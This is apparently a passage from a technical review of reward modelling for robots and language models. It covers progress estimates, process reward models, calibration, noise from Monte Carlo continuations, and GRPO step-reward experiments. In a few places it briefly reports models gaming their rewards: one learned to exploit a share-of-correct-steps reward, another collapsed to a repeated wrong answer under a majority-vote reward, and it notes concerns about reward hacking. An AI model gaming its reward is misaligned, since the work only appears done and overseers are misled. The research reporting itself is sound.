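Robometer gets around this by comparing attempts. Its training set has over a million videos, including many failures. It learns to predict the usual t/T labels for successful demonstrations. It also learns to choose the better of two videos, such as a success and a failure at the same task, which requires no progress label for the failed one.

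This greatly improved its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, but hardly changed its VOC. On unfamiliar robots and scenes, a version that learned only from time labels had a VOC of 0.93 and a Kendall's τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts gave 0.95 and 0.54, and adding the failures gave 0.94 and 0.64. The contrast was even sharper in a separate test on a set of robot failures and corrections, where Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer, with no extra training, to an ordinary vision-language model trained on that set. The ordinary model had the higher VOC, 0.73 to 0.65, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.008 on average, compared with 0.141 for Robometer.

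Comparing whole videos shows which attempt was better, but not when the worse one went wrong. This could explain why Robometer ranks attempts well but misses about half of the mistakes in RoboValue.

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore label mistakes directly. Drawing on about 100,000 recordings of real robots, they mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers. If a robot drops a cup, annotators only need to establish that it had made more progress just before the drop, and after recovering the cup, than it had right after the drop. They don't have to assign the drop an exact value, such as 15% progress. Smooth, successful videos still supply time labels, which set the overall scale.

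For a drop followed by a recovery, training adds the penalty

[ max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m) ]²

Here p is the predicted progress after the drop, p_before and p_after are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a required margin. If p_before is 0.60, p_after is 0.65 and m is 0.10, the penalty is zero for any p below 0.50. If p is 0.70, as it might be for a model that only tracks elapsed time, the penalty is 0.04.

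Nie and colleagues use the predicted progress as a potential and add the resulting shaping reward to the sparse reward for success. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, their policies succeeded 60.0% of the time on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% using Robometer and 23.3% using the sparse reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the success rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. In a more controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, they started from the same model and added either marked events or comparisons between whole videos. Adding marked events led to better policies.

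### Do policies improve with VOC?

TimeRewarder trains policies directly on predictions of elapsed time. For each task, it learns from 100 successful videos to estimate how far apart two frames are, as a fraction of the video. If the second frame comes 30% of the video later than the first, the correct estimate is +0.3, and in the opposite order it is −0.3. The model sees the two images without frame numbers, so it has to estimate the distance from their content. The agent's reward for each step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it, plus a bonus for success.

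Agents trained with TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success within 200,000 steps of practice on nine of ten simulated tasks from MetaWorld, the set of robot-arm tasks that Klissarov and colleagues also used. On nine tasks, agents learned faster and finished with a higher success rate with TimeRewarder than with the other learned rewards. TimeRewarder also beat MetaWorld's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. Without the reversed pairs of frames, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where failed grasps are common.

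TimeRewarder also had a higher VOC than GVL and VIP, a method that estimates progress towards an image of the goal. Of these two, the researchers trained policies only with VIP in the main comparison. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that a higher VOC goes with better policies, but it compares only one pair of methods, TimeRewarder and VIP.

Tests on a real robot arm compared Robometer with RoboReward-4B, which grades progress from 1 to 5. Each reward was used to improve the same pretrained policy, which initially succeeded 20% of the time. On a single-stage task, success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Robometer also had the higher VOC, 0.94 to 0.88, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the difference in success to RoboReward often giving its highest score when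 the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. A VOC test on successful videos could not have revealed this error.

Huang and colleagues then compared RynnValue with Robometer on four real tasks, using each as a potential for shaping. They tested each policy 20 times per task. Online training lets the robot practise, while offline training uses only recorded attempts.

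| Reward | Success after online training | Success after offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 48.8% | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| RynnValue-8B | 72.5% | 82.5% |

A policy that only copied the successful demonstrations succeeded 23.8% of the time.

In RoboValue's tests, however, RynnValue has a lower VOC than Robometer. The next table ranks the three models by how well their policies performed. The first two columns of results come from RoboValue, and the Kendall's τ values come from Huang and colleagues.

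| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Only Kendall's τ ranks the models in the same order as their policies. RynnValue ranks last on VOC and below Robometer on Cycle-VOC. An agent in training produces many failed attempts, so telling good attempts from bad ones plausibly matters more than ordering the frames of a successful video.

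Three models are too few to settle the matter. The policy results come from two sets of experiments on different tasks, each run by the developers of the model that did best. Huang and colleagues also multiplied RynnValue's shaping reward by 0.1 and Robometer's by 1. Liang, Lin and colleagues caution more generally that a policy's success depends on the learning algorithm and the robot's control system as well as the reward.

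A simulated experiment with Robometer controls for more of these differences. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained three versions of the model and used them as rewards on two new tasks. The version with only time labels had a VOC of 0.96 and a Kendall's τ of 0.63. Adding comparisons lowered the VOC to 0.90 but raised τ to 0.74. Adding failed attempts as well raised the VOC to 0.98 and τ to 0.92. Policies learned fastest with this last version, needing between a quarter and a half as much practice as with the sparse reward. But that version also scored highest on both measures, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

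## Whether step scores for language-model reasoning track the chance of success

Step scores are much easier to check against the true chance of success for a language model than for a robot, which would have to be put back in the same situation many times. In a reasoning task, the state is just the text so far, so researchers can give the model a partial solution, let it continue many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no discount, this success rate is a Monte Carlo estimate of the partial solution's value. That value depends on the policy that continues the solution, so one score can't be accurate for both a strong model and a weak one.

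### Where the labels come from

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label for every step. Human annotators can supply the labels, as they did for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, or a stronger language model can judge each step. The cheapest method to scale up is to have a model continue the solution several times, often eight, from the end of each step. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

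Annotators and judge models assess whether a step is correct, while continuations sampled from that step measure whether the model can still reach the answer. Suppose a model must add the numbers from 1 to 20 (the answer is 210) and succeeds 80% of the time when it starts from the question alone. The values below are invented for illustration.

| First step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards |
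|---|---|---|
| Groups the numbers into ten pairs that each add up to 21 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.80 |
| Starts adding the numbers one at a time | Yes | 0.60 |
| Gets 200 from a wrong formula, then decides to test the formula on a shorter list | No | 0.85 |

The wrong formula raises the chance of success because it leads to a check, while the slow but correct method lowers that chance because it leaves more room for mistakes.

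Li and Li give conditions under which correctness and value agree. They assume that the best policy usually follows a correct step with another correct one and succeeds more often from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. Suppose the next step is correct 90% of the time, and the chance of success is 0.8 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The value before the step is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so a correct step raises it by 0.07 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. But this calculation assumes that every correct next step has the same value, which is not true in the example above, and the model that produces the continuations is rarely close to the best policy.

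Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model (PRM) should judge the current step, and that training it on labels based on continuations turns it into a value model instead. They trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. They also used each PRM to choose among eight answers to the same question.

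| Labels | Training solutions | F1, all problems | F1, hardest problems | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

The order reverses in the last column. This would be expected if training on continuations makes a PRM predict success, since choosing an answer only requires knowing which one is likely to be right. However, the differences in that column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. The F1 results are stronger evidence, especially the comparison between the judge model and continuations, which labelled the same solutions. Continuations gave the best F1 of the three on the easiest problems, so they are weak mainly on problems that are hard for the continuing model.

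The difference between a step's correctness and its chance of success is clearest in solutions that reach a right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues checked right answers by hand and found that many rested on flawed steps, especially on harder problems. They also trained two PRMs from the same base model and tested them on such solutions. The PRM trained on labels from continuations located the error 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on human labels did so 38.2% of the time. A high score for such a solution is not a mistake as an estimate of value, because the solution did reach the right answer.

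The researchers then kept only the solutions where the judge model and the continuations agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, so the two methods disagreed on most solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

### The noise in eight continuations

A success rate from a few continuations is also a noisy estimate. If the true chance of success is p and the model continues K times, the standard error is

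√( p(1 − p) / K )

With p at 0.5 and K at 8, the standard error is about 0.18. Comparing two steps requires two such estimates, and their difference has a standard error of 0.25. In the calculation above, a correct step raised the value by only 0.07. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that most steps in solutions to competition problems hardly changed the chance of success.

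Suppose two possible steps lead to success 55% and 45% of the time, and each rate is estimated from the share of eight continuations that succeed. The better step will get the higher estimate in 56% of cases, tie in 18%, and get the lower estimate in 26%. Reducing the standard error of each estimate from 0.18 to 0.03 takes about 256 continuations per step.

Success rates estimated from a few continuations are noisy, which limits the correlation that even a perfect score can reach. Suppose the true chance of success has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35 across partial solutions, while its change from one step to the next has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a PRM's scores exactly matched the true chances, they would have a correlation of 0.94 with success rates measured from eight continuations, but their changes between steps would have a correlation of only 0.49 with the measured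 changes. A low correlation with measured changes may therefore be due to measurement noise rather than errors in the PRM.

Hard labels, which mark a step "correct" if any of eight continuations succeeds, can mislabel both correct and wrong steps. If the model succeeds 10% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled "wrong". If the model recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, that step is labeled "correct" 94% of the time. Still, Zhang and colleagues got better results from hard labels than from soft ones after filtering the data, and requiring more than one successful continuation made results worse. Their best labels for detecting errors therefore discarded most of the information about value.

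Learning from many similar steps partly averages out random noise in a PRM's training labels, but not errors that depend on the model writing the continuations. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first error identified from continuations with the first error marked by people. When the model found the question hard, it often failed even from correct steps, so the continuations placed the first error too early. A capable model could repair an early mistake and fail only after several more, so the continuations placed the first error too late.

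Their remedy uses the model's success rate on the question alone. They train mainly on questions where this rate is high, and near the suspected error they replace the hard label with

min( success rate after the step / success rate from the question, 1 )

The new label measures how much of a model's original chance of success remains after a step, not the chance itself. If a model solves the question half the time and succeeds 30% of the time after a step, the label is 0.6. A weaker model with rates of 20% and 12% gives the same label. With continuations from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method raised the F1 score for finding errors on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, about as good as training on PRM800K.

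Step labels for programs can also be corrected using unit tests, which check a finished program more reliably than a final number confirms a chain of reasoning. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function in a program as a step and starts with noisy labels from continuations. It then adjusts these labels so that a PRM trained on them better predicts which finished programs pass their tests. For each of 131 problems, the PRM chose among eight programs from OpenAI's o4-mini. Its choice was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a model that scored only whole programs, a difference of two problems.

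### Scores against measured success

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared existing PRMs' scores for partial solutions with how often continuations of those solutions reached the right answer. If the scores are calibrated, partial solutions that score 0.8 lead to a right answer about 80% of the time. The PRMs' scores tended to be too high, particularly when a weaker model continued the solution or the problems were harder than those in training. Some error is unavoidable because the PRM has no information about which model will finish the solution.

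Calibration matters when a program uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. To have a chance C of at least one right answer, it needs about

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. If a PRM reports 0.5 when the true chance is 0.1, a program aiming for 95% will make 5 attempts instead of 29, and its real chance of a right answer will be 41%.

Park and colleagues point out that only the order of scores matters for ranking partial solutions, so a badly calibrated PRM can still rank them perfectly. Such a PRM may still be unsafe as a reward, because the spacing of the scores also matters there.

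Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of error:

score − success of the current model = (score − success of the model behind the labels) + (success of the model behind the labels − success of the current model)

For example, a PRM might give a step a score of 0.70 when the model that produced the labels succeeds from that step 65% of the time and the current model succeeds 40% of the time. The score is then 0.30 too high for the current model, with 0.05 of the error coming from the PRM and 0.25 from the change of model.

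The tests used maths problems with images. When the problems resembled the training data, the errors of the process reward model (PRM) centred on zero, although they still varied. The errors were much larger on a set of geometry problems held out of training. When a weaker model continued the solutions, 16 times from each point, the PRM's scores were too high on average even for familiar kinds of problem, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

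On four further benchmarks, the average gap between a standard PRM's scores and measured success was 0.26, after grouping steps with similar scores. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. The researchers' method combines several scores for each step, giving more weight to lower scores and to scores that fit held-out data. This improved calibration, reducing the average gap to 0.19, but when the PRMs chose among 16 answers, accuracy rose only from 55.0% to 56.5%.

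Judge models can be overconfident too. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe their company's judge, which outputs a probability for each possible location of the first error. On problems that the model in training mostly failed, the judge assigned that model's final answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were right. The researchers had calibrated the judge on answers from other models.

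The judge located errors well, with an F1 score of 77.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 72.2 for a PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released. Agnihotri and Kapoor also had the model being trained re-solve problems from points in its own failed attempts. The results indicated real errors at the steps the judge had flagged, but none at steps chosen at random. This supports a link between the judge's verdicts and the chance of success, at least for serious mistakes.

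The progress score is the expected share of steps before the first error, calculated from the judge's verdicts. If a solution has ten steps, and the judge gives an 80% chance that the first error is at step 6 and a 20% chance that there is no error, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A long, correct but useless opening would raise this score without making success any more likely.

### A good correlation and near-random choices

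Kazemnejad and colleagues compared several next steps from the same point, which correlations do not do. They examined the value network that PPO trains alongside a language model to predict the model's return. This network learns from outcomes instead of an AI model's judgements, but it shows how a learned value estimate can fail. The researchers estimated the true value of each point by averaging the results of 256 continuations from it.

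The network did well by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which implies a correlation of at least 0.84. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value, it did little better than chance for most of training. This is surprisingly close to the artificial example of a scorer that gets every choice wrong despite a correlation of 0.99.

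The researchers also counted how many predictions fell within 0.05 of the true value. The network's share started low and rose to about 65%. Averages of a few continuations, nine by default, reached 70% to 90% and were much better than the network at picking the best next step. Nine continuations give a noisy estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.5, for example, their average can't fall within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. The high share therefore suggests that most partial solutions had values close to 0 or 1, where a few continuations are enough for an accurate estimate.

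The network's errors grew towards the end of solutions, while the errors of the estimates from continuations shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network had partly memorised the early steps, which resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones. The 2024 experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, so the failure may be larger or smaller in current models.

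### Promise and progress in agents

An agent that browses the web or uses other tools often takes actions that are neither correct nor incorrect. It can click the wrong link and easily return with the back button, or it may have to leave the page where it wants to post a comment in order to log in. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to argue that a PRM for agents should estimate both promise and progress. Promise is the action value, here the chance of completing the task after the action, and progress is the advantage.

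Like Setlur and colleagues, they calculate progress as the difference in promise between consecutive actions. Training penalises errors in promise and, with a separate weight, errors in these differences. If the PRM overestimates the promise of every action in an episode by 0.2, the differences are still correct and only the first penalty applies. If it overestimates one action and underestimates the next, both penalties apply. The second penalty therefore directs training towards comparisons between consecutive actions.

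This way of calculating progress assumes that an action always has the same result. Suppose a search request has a promise of 0.6, averaged over the cases where the server responds and those where it doesn't. The server then fails, and the chance of success drops to 0.3. If the agent's next action is as good as its average action, its true advantage is 0, but the difference in promise is −0.3, which penalizes that action for the server's failure.

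Continuations take a lot of computation for agents, since each one means carrying out the rest of the task. Xi and colleagues instead build labels from single episodes. They start from the PRM's current predictions and adjust each one according to how later predictions changed, giving less weight to distant changes. The last action's label is the actual outcome. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, so it needs fewer samples, but errors in the PRM's predictions feed back into its labels.

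In a search that kept the eight most promising partial attempts at each step, a 3-billion-parameter agent completed 76.0% of shopping tasks with AgentPRM and 54.5% with a model that estimated only promise. In a grid world with language instructions, the results were almost equal, at 89.8% and 89.1%. These results show that the scores can guide a search, but they don't establish how closely the scores match measured success.

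*SCRIBE* (2026) describes a simple way to bring a judge's scores closer to success rates. A language model grades each subgoal of a tool-using task from 0 to 3, and the researchers record how often the whole task succeeds after each grade. If tasks succeed as often after a 2 as after a 3, they raise the reward for a 2. But tasks with high grades may have been easier, so the success rate for each grade doesn't show how much the graded action contributed.

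### When a transcript is not enough

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the credit for an action as the expected difference in final reward between taking it and taking a reference action from the same state, when a fixed policy finishes the task. If the reference actions come from the agent's own policy, and that policy also finishes the task, this difference is the advantage.

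The survey's first proposition gives sufficient conditions for an experiment to estimate an action's credit without bias. A researcher restores the state before the action, runs the task once with the action and once with a reference action, and finishes both runs under the same rules. The estimate is the average difference in outcome over many repetitions. Using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce the noise but doesn't change what the experiment measures.

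Restoring the state requires more than showing the model the same text. An agent may already have changed a file, filled a shopping basket or used up its allowance of requests, and rerunning it from the same text doesn't undo these changes. Even in pure reasoning, feeding the text back in may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much their results differ.

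The second proposition shows what can go wrong with transcripts alone. Suppose half of a website's accounts are old and half are new. The agent can submit form A or form B. It always uses A for old accounts and B for new ones, because of something the transcript doesn't record, and it always succeeds. The following two worlds fit these transcripts equally well.

| | Form A works on | Form B works on | Credit for choosing B over A |
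|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Old accounts only | All accounts | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| World 2 | All accounts | New accounts only | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

B is the better general choice in World 1, and A is better in World 2. More transcripts of the same kind can't show which world is real, because they never include form A on a new account or form B on an old one. An AI judge may know how such websites work, but its judgment then relies on knowledge from outside the transcript. To estimate credit from recorded episodes, a researcher needs both actions to occur in comparable states, with no hidden factor that influences both the choice and the outcome.

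The survey examined 42 papers on credit assignment in detail. In 32, the proposed method responds to weak local verifiability, meaning that nobody can check whether an intermediate step was right except, at best, through a proxy. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and the count doesn't show how many of the methods succeed. Only 10 of the 42 address states that the agent can't fully observe, the condition that makes the two worlds above indistinguishable.

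## Training experiments that add step rewards to language models

If accurate value estimates make good step rewards, a language model should learn more from measured success rates than from the final answer alone. Researchers can test this without a PRM by sampling continuations during training and turning their success rates into step rewards. Whether these step rewards work better than final-answer rewards depends heavily on whether the comparison equalizes the number of updates, generated tokens or computing time.

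### How GRPO assigns credit

Most of these experiments start from GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a right answer gets a credit of +1.73 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

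Uniform credit becomes less crude when averaged over many answers, because a useful step appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that this averaging also happens within a single group. Suppose the two right answers and one of the wrong ones begin with the same words. The total credit for this shared opening is 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88, the same as if the opening had a step reward of 2/3 in all three answers. The 2/3 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value from three continuations.

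The proof assumes one update per batch of answers and equal weight for every token. During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers often shared openings, but the words after the answers diverge still get only the outcome reward. A version of GRPO that corrects for how often each shared step occurs reached higher accuracy and trained about twice as fast, without a separate PRM.

### A step reward with its costs counted

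In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,668 training runs on six small models. Some runs tested step rewards, and others tested ways of choosing which problems to train on. The researchers wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

Their main step reward uses Monte Carlo estimates of value. They cut each answer at five points and sample four continuations from the model at each cut. Each segment between cuts gets the change in estimated value as extra credit.

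Singh and colleagues first checked whether this reward pushes the model in the right direction. They used separate continuations to estimate the direction of parameter change that raises expected accuracy, then compared it with the part of the training update that GRPO could not produce by weighting whole answers differently. The cosine between the two directions was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

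Two control rewards had cosines of about 0: an implicit reward, which scores a token by how far training has shifted its probability, and the Monte Carlo reward with its scores shuffled within each answer. This suggests that varying from step to step isn't enough to give a step reward a high cosine.

In training, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but each update required generating far more tokens. With five cuts and four continuations per cut, the model writes 20 continuations for every answer. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average about half as long as a full answer, so the 20 continuations are about as long as ten answers. Continuations therefore make up about 10/11 of all generated tokens, or 91%, which matches the measured share.

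Each method had a budget of 12.25 million tokens, enough for 50 updates with the step reward and 584 without it. The run with the step reward ended 14.3 points behind. Counting tokens overstates the difference in compute, because the model writes the continuations but doesn't train on them. On the same type of GPU, the run with the step reward took 0.14 hours and plain GRPO took 0.43 hours. Plain GRPO was still 7.8 points ahead when stopped at 0.14 hours.

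The table gives results for versions of the reward that need less compute, on the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each number is the accuracy minus that of plain GRPO, in percentage points. The first row comes from a repeat of the experiment with new random seeds, so its first number differs slightly from 14.3. The last two rows replace the continuations with a critic, a simple regression that predicts success from the language model's internal state.

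| Step reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, final reward minus predicted success | +0.7 | −0.7 |

An estimate from four continuations is very rough, but this noise accounted for only 4% of the update's mean squared size, so it was not the main problem. Using one continuation instead of four made each update only slightly less effective and saved a lot of tokens. The critic needs no continuations, but fitting it added nearly a quarter to the training time, and its small lead became a small deficit once that time was counted.

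Singh and colleagues also trained four variants for as long as plain GRPO took to use its whole budget, with answers of up to 768 tokens. All four trailed plain GRPO. The closest two were 1.1 points behind, though the uncertainty range for one of them included a small lead. On three Qwen3 models, the original step reward trailed by 8 to 10 points when the number of tokens was equal.

A separate study used a higher learning rate and compared methods only at equal numbers of updates. Adding the step reward with a small weight changed the results by at most 3 points. With a large weight, the model ended 12.4 points behind plain GRPO, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. The cosine with the reference direction stayed above 0.96 throughout.

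Singh and colleagues think the heavily weighted runs over-optimised the reward. The model's choices became much more random, and by a standard measure it moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with a small weight. The cosine gives the right direction for a very small step from the current model, but it doesn't measure how far the model can safely go in that direction.

A second test, which also accounts for noise and token use, ranked the Monte Carlo rewards correctly. But its predictions of final accuracy were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high on average for the five rewards the researchers checked. This error is as large as many of the gains such a test is meant to detect.

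The equal-cost tests of step rewards covered a narrow setting, with four Qwen models of at most 4 billion parameters and only maths problems with numeric answers. The main experiments limited answers to 380 tokens, and 73% of the initial answers hit this limit, so the models partly learned to finish within it.

The researchers also adapted earlier methods instead of reproducing them. They acknowledge that the original VinePPO, which used nine continuations at every reasoning step, outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. They did not test a PRM trained in advance, which can score a step without any continuations.

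### Experiments that favour step rewards

Setlur and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewards from automatically trained PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They tried to do better by rewarding progress under a separate prover. They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems, using either the outcome reward alone or the outcome reward plus a trained model's estimate of progress. Adding the progress reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 points for both models, and the smaller model matched the outcome-only result in about a sixth of the training iterations.

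That saving excludes the continuations used to train the progress model beforehand. Counting them would reduce it, though by less per run if a developer reused the progress model in several training runs.

The progress reward also helped the model explore. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model solved over 7 percentage points more of the problems after training with the progress reward than with the outcome reward. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained with only the outcome reward did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. A progress reward, unlike an outcome reward, can encourage a promising step even if the final answer is wrong.

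In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM without using known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The PRM learned to explain its judgement of every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues used this verdict to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The model averaged 41.13% accuracy on three maths benchmarks, compared with 38% when the reward came from checking the final answer against the known one.

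In this version, GRPO spread the final verdict evenly over the whole solution, as it does with an ordinary outcome reward, so no step got its own reward. The explanations seem to have made the verdict more useful, since a PRM that judged steps without explaining them led to only 34.0%.

The next experiment used the step judgements directly, removing the credit for wrong steps in solutions with positive credit and the penalty for correct steps in solutions with negative credit. This raised accuracy to 44.0%, which is better evidence for step rewards than the original comparison. Another method, which rewarded the share of correct steps, did worst because the model learned to exploit that reward.

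The 3-point lead over known answers calls for some caution, partly because two of the three benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. In the paper's main results, the model trained on the PRM's verdicts solved one more problem in each competition than the model trained on known answers. It also did better on the other four benchmarks, and averaged 47.4% across all six, against 43.9%. But the PRM had 14 billion parameters and had learned from a still larger model, so it may have passed on knowledge that a simple answer check doesn't contain.

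Rahman and colleagues also tried a majority vote as the reward, counting an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 16 attempts. At first this worked about as well as rewarding matches with the known answers, but it collapsed after 150 training steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Votes on a fixed set of solutions, like those used to train the PRM, don't have this weakness because the model in training can't influence them.

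For agents, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, developed TASPO, a method that redistributes GRPO's credit. The agent attempts each task eight times. A separate language model extracts advice from the successful attempts and keeps only what applies to the attempt under review. TASPO then measures how much this advice would have raised or lowered the agent's probability of taking each action. The credit for turn t becomes

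A × wₜ

where the weights are positive and average 1 over the attempt. In a successful attempt with A = 1, an action that the advice supports might get 1.2 and an unsupported one 0.8. In a failed attempt with A = −1, the supported action gets −0.8 and the unsupported one −1.2. The advice can therefore shift credit between actions but can't turn the credit for a success into a penalty.

TASPO beat GRPO by 10.6 points on average over three benchmarks and three models. In household tasks simulated in text, for example, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded 86.3% of the time with TASPO and 74.2% with GRPO. Weighting each token within an action separately, instead of giving the whole action one weight, lowered TASPO's success rate to 79.7%. When the agent was trained only to imitate how it behaves with the advice, it succeeded 28.1% of the time.

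TASPO and GRPO used the same number of updates and environment interactions, but this comparison leaves out the computation for writing the advice. The GRPO baseline also looks weak in places. On one of the seven question-answering datasets, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% before training and 26.4% after training with GRPO. This dataset accounts for more than half of TASPO's average gain on question answering with that model. The preprint leaves blank the values of two settings that control the weights, so other researchers can't yet reproduce the result exactly.

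### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from which model's judgement the reward reflects. Singh and colleagues sampled continuations from the model in training, so that model was its own prover. By Setlur and colleagues' reasoning, the resulting advantages add nothing new to the average update and can only make it less noisy, which fits a lead of 1.5 points at equal updates. The progress reward came from a different policy, while ScalePRM and TASPO used larger language models. Their gains may therefore come partly from extra information rather than from finer credit assignment.

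The compute needed for each score also matters, especially in long tasks. With a fixed number of cuts, continuations multiply the compute for an attempt by the same factor however long it is. If every step is scored, the factor grows with the number of steps. For an agent that takes 64 turns, nine continuations from each of the 63 points between turns would take about 280 times as much compute as the attempt itself (9 × 63 / 2). A trained PRM only has to read the attempt. The case against Monte Carlo rewards therefore doesn't carry over directly to AI-generated scores, which are most attractive where continuations take the most compute.

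Longer tasks also leave more room for better credit assignment to help. TASPO's average gain was about 17 points on household tasks of up to 50 turns, 11 points on shopping tasks of up to 15 turns, and 4 points on question answering of up to 4 turns. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Outcome rewards fail when the model almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete text. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned the task, but one that started at 0.5% never did. With eight answers per group, 25% of GRPO's groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 3.5%, but only 4% do when it is 0.5%.

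Clay and colleagues argue that an accurate dense reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at the start. They could ensure accuracy because they built the rewards for toy tasks, such as a single competition problem where they gave partial credit for five known parts of the solution. A Monte Carlo reward would not help here because the continuations would fail too. TASPO has the same limitation because it needs a successful attempt to learn from. In such tasks, the step scores have to come from a judge that already has some information about the solution.

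The maths experiments, by contrast, are a favourable setting for outcome rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit, while a PRM can be biased or badly calibrated. ScalePRM's reward doesn't need known answers, so it may be more useful where nobody has them, but Rahman and colleagues tested it only on maths.

A small change to the baseline can affect accuracy as much as a new reward. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate for plain GRPO, one small model improved by 1.9 points, but another model's accuracy fell by about 3 points. Differences of this size could explain much of ScalePRM's 3-point lead, but they are less likely to explain the much larger gains from TASPO and the progress reward.

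Step rewards also have a weight to tune, which plain GRPO doesn't. *SCRIBE* tested several weights for its subgoal grades, with the rest of the weight going to the final outcome. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.8% on a maths benchmark when the grades had a weight of 0.3, 92.1% at 0.1 and 82.7% at 0.7. Tuning this weight gives a method an advantage over an untuned baseline.

The best weight may also change during training. In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a heavier weight on step-level advantages made an agent improve faster early on but finish with slightly lower performance. HuRL is designed to address this trade-off by gradually relying less on the heuristic.

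### What model developers report

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, presented in January 2025, using GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because they may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. This objection applies to learned scores of whole answers as well as of steps.

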